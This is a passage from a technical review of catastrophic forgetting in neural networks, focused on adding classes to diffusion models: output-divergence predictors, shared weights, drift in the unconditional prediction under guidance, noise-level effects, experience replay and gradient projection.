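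*CapTrack* (2026), however, compared small, medium and large language models on many abilities and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. The two results may be compatible, because the first study measured loss on the pretraining data while *CapTrack* measured particular skills and habits, and a model can lose a skill while still predicting ordinary text well.

A test on robot-control models is more relevant here because the original model generates actions with flow matching. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained versions of several sizes from scratch. The smallest had a forgetting score of 0.11, and the one with the largest action-generating part had −0.05, meaning it got slightly better at old tasks. Replacing flow matching with ordinary regression made little difference, which suggests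 that the flow-matching loss is not a major cause of forgetting.

Pretraining on broad data also usually reduces forgetting. Sanket Mehta and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is because pretrained weights lie where the loss curves less, so moving them the same distance does less damage. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that the longer a language model has been pretrained, the more it forgets when its weights change by a given amount.

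*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested the role of curvature by pretraining language models with an optimiser designed to find weights where nearby weights also give a low loss. After pretraining, these models performed no better than those trained with a standard optimiser, and sometimes worse, but they forgot less when fine-tuned to the same performance. This is good evidence for the curvature argument, but it is of limited use to someone adding a class to a small generator, which has usually been trained only on its old classes, without broad pretraining.

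### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a measure based on the model's outputs predicts forgetting better than the movement of the weights, which is the predictor the expansion suggests. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source, much as naive fine-tuning trains a generator on images of a new class. In RL, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones.

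One study compared training methods on two models: a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion, trained to pick up a can. Each method was tried with dozens of training settings, and the models were then tested on unrelated older abilities. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) forgot much less than the others.

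Their explanation is that forgetting depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\pi$ is the model afterwards and $x$ is an input from the new task $\tau$. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions. It requires no old data to compute.

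A thorough test of this used a small network that had learned to tell even digits from odd ones and to classify clothing. The network was then trained further on digits alone to measure how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions solved the task. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total size of the weight changes and 52% to 55% for changes in the network's internal activations. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

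One rival predictor was the size of the weight changes, with each change weighted by the Fisher information, an estimate of the old loss's curvature. The expansion suggests this should predict forgetting well, but it accounted for only 58%, probably because the weights had moved too far for an estimate made at the old minimum to remain accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This suggests that RL's advantage comes from the solution it reaches. RL samples from the model's own outputs, so it tends to find a solution near the ones the model already favours. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

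*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.2 percentage points on the task but lost 27.8 on others, while RL gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. But the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in the paper's experiments. The paper attributes RL's lower forgetting to training on the model's own recent outputs. Supervised fine-tuning also forgot little when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

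A second, weaker challenge to Shenfeld and colleagues' law comes from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, by Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026). Their RL-trained model kept more of its old skills than their supervised one, even though it diverged more from the original. However, they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas the law concerns divergence on the new one. They also studied only one model, and their RL run started from the supervised version.

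Supervised fine-tuning does not always do worse than RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models trained on the same answers from a larger model. The one from the larger model's family forgot much less than the one from a different family, and it beat the RL models on one test of scientific knowledge. This fits the idea behind the law, because training on answers close to what a model would have produced changes its outputs less.

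Adding a class leaves little room for that kind of choice, because the training images determine what the new label should produce. Every successful method therefore has to move the output for that label equally far. In the toy model, naive fine-tuning and freezing $w$ both move the new output from 1 to 3, but only naive fine-tuning changes the old output. The law is useful for comparing different solutions to a task, but not for ranking methods that reach the same solution by changing different weights.

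### Erased or only hard to reach?

The toy model also shows that a network can retain old knowledge even when its output is wrong. After naive fine-tuning, the old output is 2, and moving the old offset to −1 repairs it completely. Real networks often behave similarly. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned language models on random labels until they seemed to have lost a skill. A linear classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still recover the right answers about as well as before.

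Forgetting can partly reverse during training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose answers came only from the second list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

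The explanation resembles the drift of $w$. Each fact activates the network in a pattern that partly overlaps with the pattern for every other fact. In a simplified model of the network, the internal state $h_{\text{old}}$ for any old fact changes at the rate

$$\frac{d h_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -s\,\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the overlap and $\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together towards the new answers and keep their positions relative to one another. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact.

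The recovery depends on normalisation layers. These keep the size of the internal signals fixed, so as the common shift grows, the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. Learning the new facts also requires that part, so training eventually reverses the shift. In a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, the old facts recovered when the new ones were arbitrary pairings of names and answers, but not when the new facts followed a pattern, such as car models and their makers, because the common shift stayed useful. Even in that case, removing the largest single component of each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

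The second case may be the better guide for image classes, because images of the same class have much in common. Zając and colleagues' diffusion model showed no lasting recovery of that kind, since it ended up producing only images like those of the last pair.

Another test is how quickly an old ability returns. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a small model trained on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. If French was reintroduced before then, the model recovered it immediately. After longer training on English, it relearned French much less readily. Fast relearning alone would be weak evidence that the model had retained French, since a trained network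 might pick up any language quickly. The decline with longer training is stronger evidence because it suggests that something specific to French was still there at first and later disappeared. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* uses recovery speed in a similar way for image generators.

Luo and colleagues traced the two stages to different kinds of weight movement in models trained on an artificial grammar. The loss of output comes from a steady push in one direction and takes time proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss of the representation comes from random variation between training batches, which accumulates as a random walk and takes time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes the output loss happen about three times sooner and the representation loss about nine times sooner. A penalty that pulled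 the weights back towards their pretrained values could preserve the representation, but it did not stop the initial loss of output.

A lower learning rate should therefore allow the same steady progress with less damage to the old classes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, cutting the rate tenfold reduced forgetting during supervised fine-tuning, but the model never performed as well on the new task as it did at the higher rate, even with five times as many passes through the data.

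## What does sharing one network do to forgetting in diffusion models?

Any neural network can forget in the ways described so far, but diffusion models share their weights unusually widely, using the same ones for every noise level as well as every class. Guided sampling also relies on a prediction made without a class label, and all the classes share that prediction.

### Which weights belong to a class?

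DiT-XL/2, the largest diffusion transformer that Peebles and Xie built, has about 675 million weights (Bahram, Shateri and Granger, 2025, *DogFit*). A frozen, ready-made autoencoder first compresses a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. The transformer cuts this grid into 256 patches, turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers, and passes the vectors through 28 blocks.

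Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between patches, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each patch separately. It also has a modulation layer, which computes the scales and shifts described earlier. The sizes of these layers give the following approximate counts.

| Part of DiT-XL/2 | Weights | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 297 million | 44% |
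| Modulation layers | 223 million | 33% |
| Attention layers | 149 million | 22% |
| Input, output and step-number layers | 4 million | 0.6% |
| Table of class vectors | 1.2 million | 0.2% |

Only the last row contains class-specific weights, and it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so fewer than two in every million weights are specific to any one class.

The network shares all its weights across the thousand noise levels. It encodes each step number as 256 fixed wave values, which the same two small layers convert into the step vector. Deja, Trzciński and colleagues (2022), in *On Analyzing Generative and Denoising Capabilities of Diffusion-based Deep Generative Models*, note that designers normally use a single network for all steps because it saves computation and memory.

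A U-Net divides its weights in much the same way. It shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry detail from the first half to the second. Most of its weights are in convolution filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, and it also has some attention layers at the lower resolutions. Every class and step uses the same filters and the same layers for computing scales and shifts. Zając and colleagues gave their model the task number as a list of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying a weight matrix by this list picks out one column, which is equivalent to looking up a row in a table.

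### How training on a new class changes an old one

The attention, feed-forward and convolution weights compute the features that images are made from. If cars and bicycles both depend on a filter that helps draw wheels, adjusting it for bicycles also changes how the model draws cars.

The modulation layers provide a less obvious route. A modulation layer computes

$$m_c = W a_c + b$$

where $a_c$ is the sum of the step and class vectors after a fixed nonlinear function, and $m_c$ holds the scales and shifts for class $c$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new-class loss with respect to $m_{\text{new}}$. One step of gradient descent changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, a_{\text{new}}^{\top}$ and $b$ by $-\eta\, g$. At the same noise level, the old class's scales and shifts therefore change by

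$$\Delta m_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,\left(1 + a_{\text{new}}^{\top} a_{\text{old}}\right) g$$

This is the same direction in which the new class's values move, unless the dot product is −1 or lower. A positive dot product is more likely, because both vectors include the same step vector. The row for "dog" can therefore stay unchanged while the scales and shifts it produces drift towards those of the new class.

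### When the no-label prediction changes

Naive fine-tuning does not change the embedding rows of the old classes, but it does train the row for the null label, which typically replaces one in ten class labels during training. Since every training image is now of the new class, the model learns to generate that class when given no label, instead of images from the whole collection.

Suppose that the labelled prediction for an old class has survived intact, but the no-label prediction has changed by $d$. The guidance formula then gives

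$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{after}} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + d\big) = \tilde\epsilon_{\text{before}} - w\,d$$

The guided prediction for the old class is now wrong at every denoising step by $w$ times the change. Without guidance ($w = 0$), this error disappears.

A one-dimensional example shows which way the samples move. Let each image be a single number and each class a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An old class has its centre at $\mu_c$, and the no-label prediction describes a bell curve of the same width centred at $m$. Guided samples then follow a bell curve centred at

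$$\mu_c + w\,(\mu_c - m)$$

so guidance pushes samples away from whatever the no-label prediction describes. In the table, the old class is at 1, the old collection as a whole is at 0 and the new class is at 3.

| Guidance $w$ | Old class before, $m = 0$ | Old class after, $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −5 |

Guidance used to make the old class more distinct from the average image, but now it pushes the class away from the new one. If the old class is dogs and the new one is bicycles, guided images of dogs might lose features the two classes share, such as outdoor backgrounds. Damage through the trunk has the opposite effect, drawing old classes towards the new one. In a model that has forgotten completely, the labelled and no-label predictions both match the new class. Their difference is then close to zero, so increasing the guidance doesn't bring the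 old class back.

### Tests of the no-label prediction

The closest tests come from research on moving a pretrained model to a new domain. In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Without any input, Stable Diffusion produced plausible images, but the fine-tuned models did not. They attribute this to the small share of training examples, usually 5% to 20%, that teach the no-label prediction, and to the limited capacity of the network, which makes predictions both with and without labels.

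They then took the no-label prediction from the original model and the labelled prediction from the fine-tuned model, with no further training. For Versatile Diffusion, which generates variations of a given picture, this improved FID from 8.38 to 6.68. FID improved to 6.29 when the no-label prediction came from PixArt-α, an unrelated model with a different architecture.

*Domain Guidance* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a DiT-XL/2 for 24,000 steps on each of seven image collections and made the same substitution. On Stanford Cars, the fine-tuned model had an FID of 6.57 with labels and 22.8 without. The table compares three papers' results from substituting the original model's no-label prediction. SiT is a flow-based model with a similar transformer.

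| Experiment | Own no-label prediction | Original model's |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, DiT, seven datasets | 13.69 | 11.55 |
| Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, DiT, SUN397 (scenes) | 17.12 | 14.51 |
| Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, DiT, Food101 | 18.31 | 17.67 |
| Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, DiT, Caltech101 (objects) | 24.05 | 24.15 |
| Bahram and colleagues, DiT, five labelled datasets | 14.46 | 13.09 |
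| Bahram and colleagues, SiT, five labelled datasets | 10.73 | 11.16 |

The substitution usually helps. It made FID slightly worse for SiT, but when Bahram and colleagues used DINOv2 features to measure the distance instead, the distance improved from 281 to 240.

These gains could have occurred even if fine-tuning hadn't damaged the no-label prediction. Zhong and colleagues show that guidance with the original model's no-label prediction equals ordinary guidance plus a term, $w\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\text{new domain} \mid x_t)$, that pulls samples towards the new domain. Ordinary guidance would lack this pull even with an undamaged no-label prediction for the new domain. They also found that fine-tuning a separate no-label model on bird photographs for longer made the guided birds worse. They blame forgetting and overfitting, but a weaker pull could also explain the result, because the pull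 would fade as that model moved away from the original.

If a model that has gained a class still makes the same labelled predictions for the old classes, guiding it with the original model's no-label prediction restores the old guided samples exactly. But none of the three papers measured the original classes, so they don't show how much of the damage to old classes comes from drift in the no-label prediction. A direct test would generate each old class from the fine-tuned model in three ways: without guidance, with guidance from its own no-label prediction, and with guidance from the original's. Any improvement from the second to the third would show how much harm the drift had done. Using the original's prediction does, however, require keeping a second model in memory during sampling.

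The *Domain Guidance* experiments also offer a little evidence that the two predictions compete for the shared network. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned some models without the null label and took the no-label prediction from the original model. With the number of labelled training steps held equal, FID improved slightly on paintings (16.76 to 16.33), Caltech101 (23.05 to 22.93) and fungi (12.22 to 11.83).

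### Forgetting by noise level

A diffusion model can forget more at some noise levels than at others, even though one network handles them all. The naively fine-tuned model of Zając and colleagues, whose forgetting did not show in its likelihood, got worse mainly at high noise. Its loss on the first task barely rose at step 50 of 1,000, where the original image has a weight of about 0.98 in the noisy input, but rose substantially at step 700, where the weight is 0.08.

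The model can still denoise well at low noise levels, but this does not recover an old class. If the high-noise steps have already produced the outline of a bicycle for the label "dog", the low-noise steps will only sharpen the bicycle.

A diffusion model may forget old classes less completely when it rehearses them. In initial results from *GUIDE* (2024), which trained a diffusion model partly on its own samples, forgetting appeared as reduced variety in the generated images. *GUIDE* links this loss of variety to a known weakness of diffusion models, which rarely produce unusual examples even before any forgetting.

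Deja and colleagues had earlier found a similar division in a model trained on only one dataset, CIFAR-10. They added noise to images and measured how well the model recovered the originals, first on CIFAR-10 and then on photographs of faces, which it was not trained on. Over roughly the 10% of steps with the least noise, the error was almost the same for both datasets. With more noise, it grew faster for the faces. They describe a diffusion model as combining a denoiser, which works on many kinds of image, and a generator, which depends on the training data, with a gradual transition between them.

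They also built a model with two separate networks, a single-pass denoiser for the least noisy images and a diffusion model for the rest. The table shows FID for the version in which the denoiser removed only a very small amount of noise.

| Training loss | Dataset | One shared network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Fashion-MNIST | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Likelihood bound | CIFAR-10 | 26 | 15 |
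| Likelihood bound | CelebA (faces) | 23 | 16 |
| Usual noise-prediction loss | Fashion-MNIST | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Usual noise-prediction loss | CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Usual noise-prediction loss | CelebA (faces) | 4.9 | 7.4 |

With the likelihood bound, the least noisy step alone accounts for about 75% of the loss, so it dominates the training of a shared network. Using separate networks removes this competition between steps and improves results on all three datasets. With the usual loss, which weights the steps equally, the shared network does better on both colour-image datasets.

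The denoiser transfers only partly between datasets. When Deja and colleagues made it remove more noise and trained it on ImageNet instead of faces, the FID of the generated faces rose from 17.0 to 25.6. The paper's main table gives 22 instead of 17.0, which would make the increase smaller, but either way the denoiser had learned something specific to its training images.

### The "chain of forgetting"

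*Diffusion Tuning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied the same division by switching models partway through sampling. A DiT fine-tuned on a new dataset started each image, and the original model ran the last 10% of the steps. The images were as good as those from the fine-tuned model alone, or slightly better. As the original model took over more of the steps, FID on the new dataset first improved, then worsened because the original model began to distort objects it had not learned.

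They call this pattern the chain of forgetting. A model moving to a new domain can keep what it learned for low-noise steps, but must replace more of what it learned at higher noise levels. The early improvement also suggests that fine-tuning had slightly harmed the low-noise steps, probably through overfitting to the small new dataset. This is compatible with Zając and colleagues' finding that the loss on old data barely changed at step 50, since FID may respond to differences too small to show up in the loss.

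*Diffusion Tuning* gives a theoretical explanation based on the best possible estimate of the clean image,

$$F(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_0 \mid x_t\right]$$

for a finite training set. As the noise approaches its maximum, the input reveals nothing about the image, and $F$ approaches the average of all the training images. Replacing the training set with images of a new class therefore replaces the correct answer at this end entirely. As the noise approaches zero, $F$ approaches the training image closest to the input.

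This result explains forgetting at high noise well, but it explains less convincingly why denoising transfers at low noise. A perfect estimator that had learned only cars would turn a slightly noisy mushroom into the nearest car. Zhong and colleagues argue that a large training set has something close to most inputs. But in Zając and colleagues' experiment, each new task contained just two classes, and the model could still denoise the old ones. Denoising more likely transfers because real networks fall short of the perfect estimator and learn general rules about edges and textures, which also work on images outside the training set.

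The paper's method, Diff-Tuning, gives each noise level its own balance between old and new. Before fine-tuning, the original model generates a stock of images. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-t)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t, t)\rVert^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\hat x_t$ is a noisy version of a stored image, $x_t$ is a noisy version of a new one, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The stored images matter most at low noise and the new ones at high noise. On eight new datasets, this reduced the average FID from 14.36 with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.63. Both halves of the weighting contributed. Using all 1.2 million real ImageNet images in place of the generated ones gave worse results, which suggests that the stock does more than supply extra training data.

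For adding a class, Diff-Tuning's weighting should be reversed, because it protects low-noise skills, which survive fairly well anyway, and lets the high-noise ones degrade. Diff-Tuning also uses the stored images without their labels, so nothing in the loss ties an old label to its class. These choices suit its goal of doing well on the new domain. A method for keeping old classes needs to train at high noise on labeled old examples or some labeled substitute for them.

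Shared weights also make it hard to protect only some noise levels. Zhong and colleagues point out that a penalty on changing the weights acts on all noise levels at once, while a loss on old examples can target particular ones. At high noise, different images also give gradients in similar directions, which affects how a method can identify the important weights for a penalty to protect.

### What the new class gains from the trunk

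The shared trunk also reduces the training needed to add a class. Peebles and Xie's two-week training run used about 1.8 billion images, counting repeats. The fine-tuning runs in *Domain Guidance* used batches of 32 for 24,000 steps, or about 770,000 images, and took about six hours on a single GPU. With the original model's no-label prediction, the fine-tuned model reached an FID of 3.52 on bird photographs. Zhong and colleagues did not train a new model for the same six hours, so the exact saving is unknown, but a network of this size could hardly learn to generate images from so few examples.

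Freezing the trunk and the null row would prevent training on a new class from damaging an old one. Only the new class's own 1,152 weights would then be trained. This is much like the toy model with $w$ frozen, except that there the new class's weights are guaranteed to be able to produce the right output, and here they might not be. In practice, people usually choose how much of the trunk to train. *Diffusion Tuning* compares full fine-tuning with several methods that train only a small set of weights, and gives their average FID on the eight new datasets.

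| Method | What it trains | Average FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 14.36 |
| DiffFit | Bias terms and a few scale factors | 12.81 |
| BitFit | Bias terms | 16.82 |
| AdaptFormer | Small added layers | 18.70 |
| VPT-Deep | Extra learned input vectors in each block | 26.80 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to weight matrices | 81.25 |

Most of the restricted methods learned the new data less well than full fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because Zhong and colleagues took the last four rows from an earlier paper and used larger batches for DiffFit. The LoRA result probably reflects poor settings rather than a real limit of the method, since such methods often need much higher learning rates than full fine-tuning.

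Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily change the model less. DiffFit trains only 0.12% of the weights, but at ten times the usual learning rate, and the total squared distance its weights moved from their original values was 2.42 times that of full fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign of heavy damage to the original knowledge. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the harm depends on how sharply the loss on the old classes curves in the directions the weights moved, and they did not measure performance on those classes. Changes to a small number of weights are also easy to store separately and switch off, which is the idea behind class-specific adapters.

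Generators provide some direct evidence that training less of the trunk spares the shared parts. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found that their substitution helped less with ControlNet and GLIGEN, which add new layers to Stable Diffusion, because the no-label prediction had deteriorated less.

### Evidence from a classifier

Work on deliberate erasure has tested freezing more systematically. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) trained a classifier on 26 classes in four visual styles, then made it forget sketches of tigers. They measured how much accuracy each of the other 25 classes lost, and how closely that loss correlated with the class's visual similarity to tigers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the loss rose in exact proportion to similarity.

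They repeated the erasure, each time letting different parts of the backbone (the classifier's shared image-processing network) change. Accuracy on the retained classes was 96.0% before erasure.

| Part of the backbone trained | Error on sketched tigers | Accuracy on retained classes | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 92.1% | 0.52 |
| LoRA in the last stage | 66.6% | 89.3% | 0.54 |
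| LoRA in the last two stages | 62.7% | 87.0% | 0.64 |
| All of the last stage | 96.1% | 77.9% | 0.76 |

Damage to the retained classes increased as more of the backbone became trainable, and it followed similarity more closely. A fair comparison is between the frozen backbone and LoRA in the last two stages, which erased tigers to almost the same degree, though LoRA lost five more points of accuracy on everything else. Comparing the first and last rows is unfair because the frozen version erased tigers much less fully.

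Several things weaken the result. All four runs included a loss term that deliberately spread the erasure to similar images. When the whole last stage was trainable, removing this term lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.63, which left much of the pattern in place. But the table covers only one erased class, and most of the correlation came from lions, whose accuracy fell by 75%. A rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme cases, did not rise steadily from row to row.

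Ahmed and colleagues also showed that a model can avoid heavy forgetting even when its classes share a backbone. They erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in separate runs, without the spreading term. The classifier stopped recognising the erased class altogether, while the other nine kept 98.5% of their earlier accuracy on average. The training loss in these runs also penalised changes to the model's outputs on the retained classes, unlike the loss in naive fine-tuning.

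The direction of the effect probably carries over to generators, since they also rely on shared features, but its size may not. Erasure pushes a class's outputs away from the right answer, while adding a class pulls shared weights towards the new class. A classifier also always receives a clear image, but a diffusion model starts from noise and has only the label to indicate the class, so its high-noise steps may be more fragile than anything in a classifier. With its backbone frozen, Ahmed and colleagues' classifier could still adjust the layers that combine image and label, which all the classes share, whereas a generator with a frozen trunk could adjust only its class vectors.

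### Does the architecture matter?

The experiments above do not show whether a transformer forgets more or less than a U-Net. Zając and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on small grey images and measured the old tasks. The *Domain Guidance* and *Diffusion Tuning* experiments started from a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet and measured the new data. Any difference in forgetting could come from size, pretraining or the images. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues included both architectures, but gave them different tasks. Bahram and colleagues compared DiT with SiT, but the two have similar transformers, so the comparison is between training methods. Large text-to-image models differ in training data and text processing as well as architecture, so comparing their drift does not isolate the effect of architecture.

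Convolutional networks and transformers may forget differently, because a convolution filter responds to a small neighbourhood while attention can connect any two patches. A change to an attention layer may therefore affect the layout of the whole image. How the label enters the network may matter as much. Peebles and Xie also tried feeding the step and class vectors to the transformer as two extra patches, which removes the need for modulation layers. The label then passes through the same attention and feed-forward layers as the image, so changes to those layers directly affect how the network processes the label. After 400,000 training steps, this version had nearly twice the FID of the one with modulation layers. Peebles and Xie compared only image quality, so the effect on forgetting is unknown.

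Mixture-of-experts denoisers are another option. Some of their layers have several versions, called experts, and a small router chooses which ones process each input. Whether this would reduce forgetting depends on how the router assigns experts. If it assigns them by noise level, as Deja and colleagues did in a simple way with two networks, all the classes still share the high-noise expert, where most of the forgetting happens. If it assigns them by class, a new class could use an expert that the old classes rarely use. But all the classes also share the router, so training on the new class could change which experts are used for the old labels.

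A fair comparison would train a U-Net, a transformer and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size on the same classes in the same order, stopping each when it had learned the new class equally well. It would score the old classes separately, with and without guidance, at several noise levels. The scores without guidance would reflect damage to the labelled predictions alone, so comparing them with the guided scores would show how much the no-label prediction added to the damage.

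## How much does keeping some old data help?

Experience replay adds a second term, computed on a store of real images from the old classes, to the loss of naive fine-tuning:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{store}}(\theta)$$

Both terms are the usual noise-prediction loss, one averaged over new images and the other over stored ones. The replay weight $\lambda$ sets how much the old images count. With $\lambda = 0$, minimizing this loss is naive fine-tuning. If the store holds every old image and $\lambda$ equals the number of old images divided by the number of new ones, it is joint training. For the last of five equally sized tasks, that ratio is 4.

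In classifiers, keeping even a few old images per class prevents much of the loss in accuracy. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) trained networks five classes at a time on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They added ten stored images to every batch of ten new ones. Average accuracy was 40.6% with no stored images, about 56% with one per class and up to 68.5% with thirteen per class, compared with 68.3% for joint training.

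### Two hundred images per task

For diffusion models, the clearest test is the five-task experiment by Zając and colleagues. They stored 200 of the 12,000 images available for each pair of classes (under 2%), tried replay weights of 1 and 0.01, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table also includes generative replay, which trains on samples from the old model.

| Method | MNIST: average FID | MNIST: FID forgetting | Fashion-MNIST: average FID | Fashion-MNIST: FID forgetting |
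|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 61.97 | 55.59 | 107.53 | 94.57 |
| L2 penalty | 46.02 | 13.11 | 95.46 | −1.76 |
| Experience replay, weight 1 | 15.56 | 10.62 | 31.34 | 19.28 |
| Experience replay, weight 0.01 | 6.37 | 1.00 | 18.27 | 5.36 |
| Generative replay, weight 1 | 10.36 | 5.35 | 31.61 | 19.60 |

Experience replay removes most of the damage at either weight, and the smaller weight works much better. The differences are far larger than the standard errors, which are below 1 at both weights.

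The model learned new classes about equally well whether the old classes had full weight or a hundredth of it. On MNIST, the average FID just after learning was 4.94 at full weight and 5.37 at the reduced weight, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 12.06 and 12.91. The smaller weight gave better results because the model retained the old classes better, not because it had more room for the new ones.

### Overfitting to the store

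The cause is repetition. If each training step rehearsed 100 images from a store of 200, each stored image would appear about 10,000 times during the second task alone. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) points out that a diffusion model that fitted a finite set of images perfectly would generate only those images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites theory in which the training time before memorisation grows in proportion to the dataset's size. By that rule, a model would memorise 200 stored digits 60 times sooner than the 12,000 images of a full task.

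Zając and colleagues detected the overfitting by comparing the loss on the stored images with the loss on other images of the same classes. At diffusion step 50 of 1,000, where there is little noise, the loss on the first task's stored images dropped sharply once training had moved past that task, while the loss on the others rose. At the noisier step 700, no such gap appeared, and replay did better than naive fine-tuning. They suggest that memorising helps training more at low-noise steps because the loss is larger there. They also suggest that the heavy random noise at high-noise steps makes memorising harder because every copy of a stored image looks different.

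Zając and colleagues examined two steps out of a thousand, too few to show where the problem is worst. Other work suggests that it is worst at intermediate noise levels. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) found that the gap between training and validation error was widest at these levels and grew as the dataset shrank. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) measured noise by $\sigma$, the weight of the noise divided by the weight of the image. A model trained on about a thousand images reproduced them clearly at $\sigma = 3.2$ but not at $\sigma = 8.4$. In one of the paper's experiments, leaving out $\sigma$ values from 1 to 5 during training nearly eliminated copying. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, that range runs from about step 260 to step 565, between the two steps that Zając and colleagues examined.

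Lowering the replay weight weakens the pull towards the stored images at every step and nearly removes the damage to likelihood described earlier. On Fashion-MNIST, bits per dimension worsened by 0.77 at full weight but by 0.03 at a weight of 0.01.

Even a small $\lambda$ can protect the old classes, as the toy model with one shared weight shows. Training on both of its classes ends at $w = 5/3$ for any $\lambda$ above zero, because the model can fit both classes at once, and once the new class fits, nothing opposes correcting the old class's error. A small $\lambda$ only makes the return slower. Real networks have no such guarantee, but the MNIST result suggests that they often have enough spare capacity for something similar.

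Memorisation harms classifiers much less. Chaudhry and colleagues stored one image of each of the ten digits, then trained a network on rotated digits. The network soon fitted the ten stored images perfectly. Training on the stored images alone cut accuracy on the original digits from 85% to 40%, but training on them together with the new data gave better accuracy than training on the new data alone. They conclude that the new data regularise the network. When the rotation was large enough for an upside-down 2 to resemble a 5, the new data did harm instead, and accuracy fell to 30%.

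Memorising a few examples harms a generator more than a classifier, because a generator has to reproduce the variety within a class and not just its boundary with other classes. If each memorises a single 7, the classifier may still recognise most 7s, but the generator may draw only that one. Training length also differed, with the classifiers making a single pass through the new data and the diffusion model training for 20,000 steps per task.

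If the overfitting occurs only at low and middle noise levels, that is another reason to concentrate rehearsal at the high-noise steps. Zając and colleagues suggest using the structure of the steps to improve replay but did not test the idea.

### Gradient projection

Another way to limit overfitting is to use the store only to block harmful updates. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, do this with a small change to each training step:

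1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of new images.
2. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of the loss on a random batch from the store.
3. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, the step does no first-order harm to the stored images, so update the weights with $g$ as usual.
4. If the product is negative, remove the harmful part of $g$ first:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

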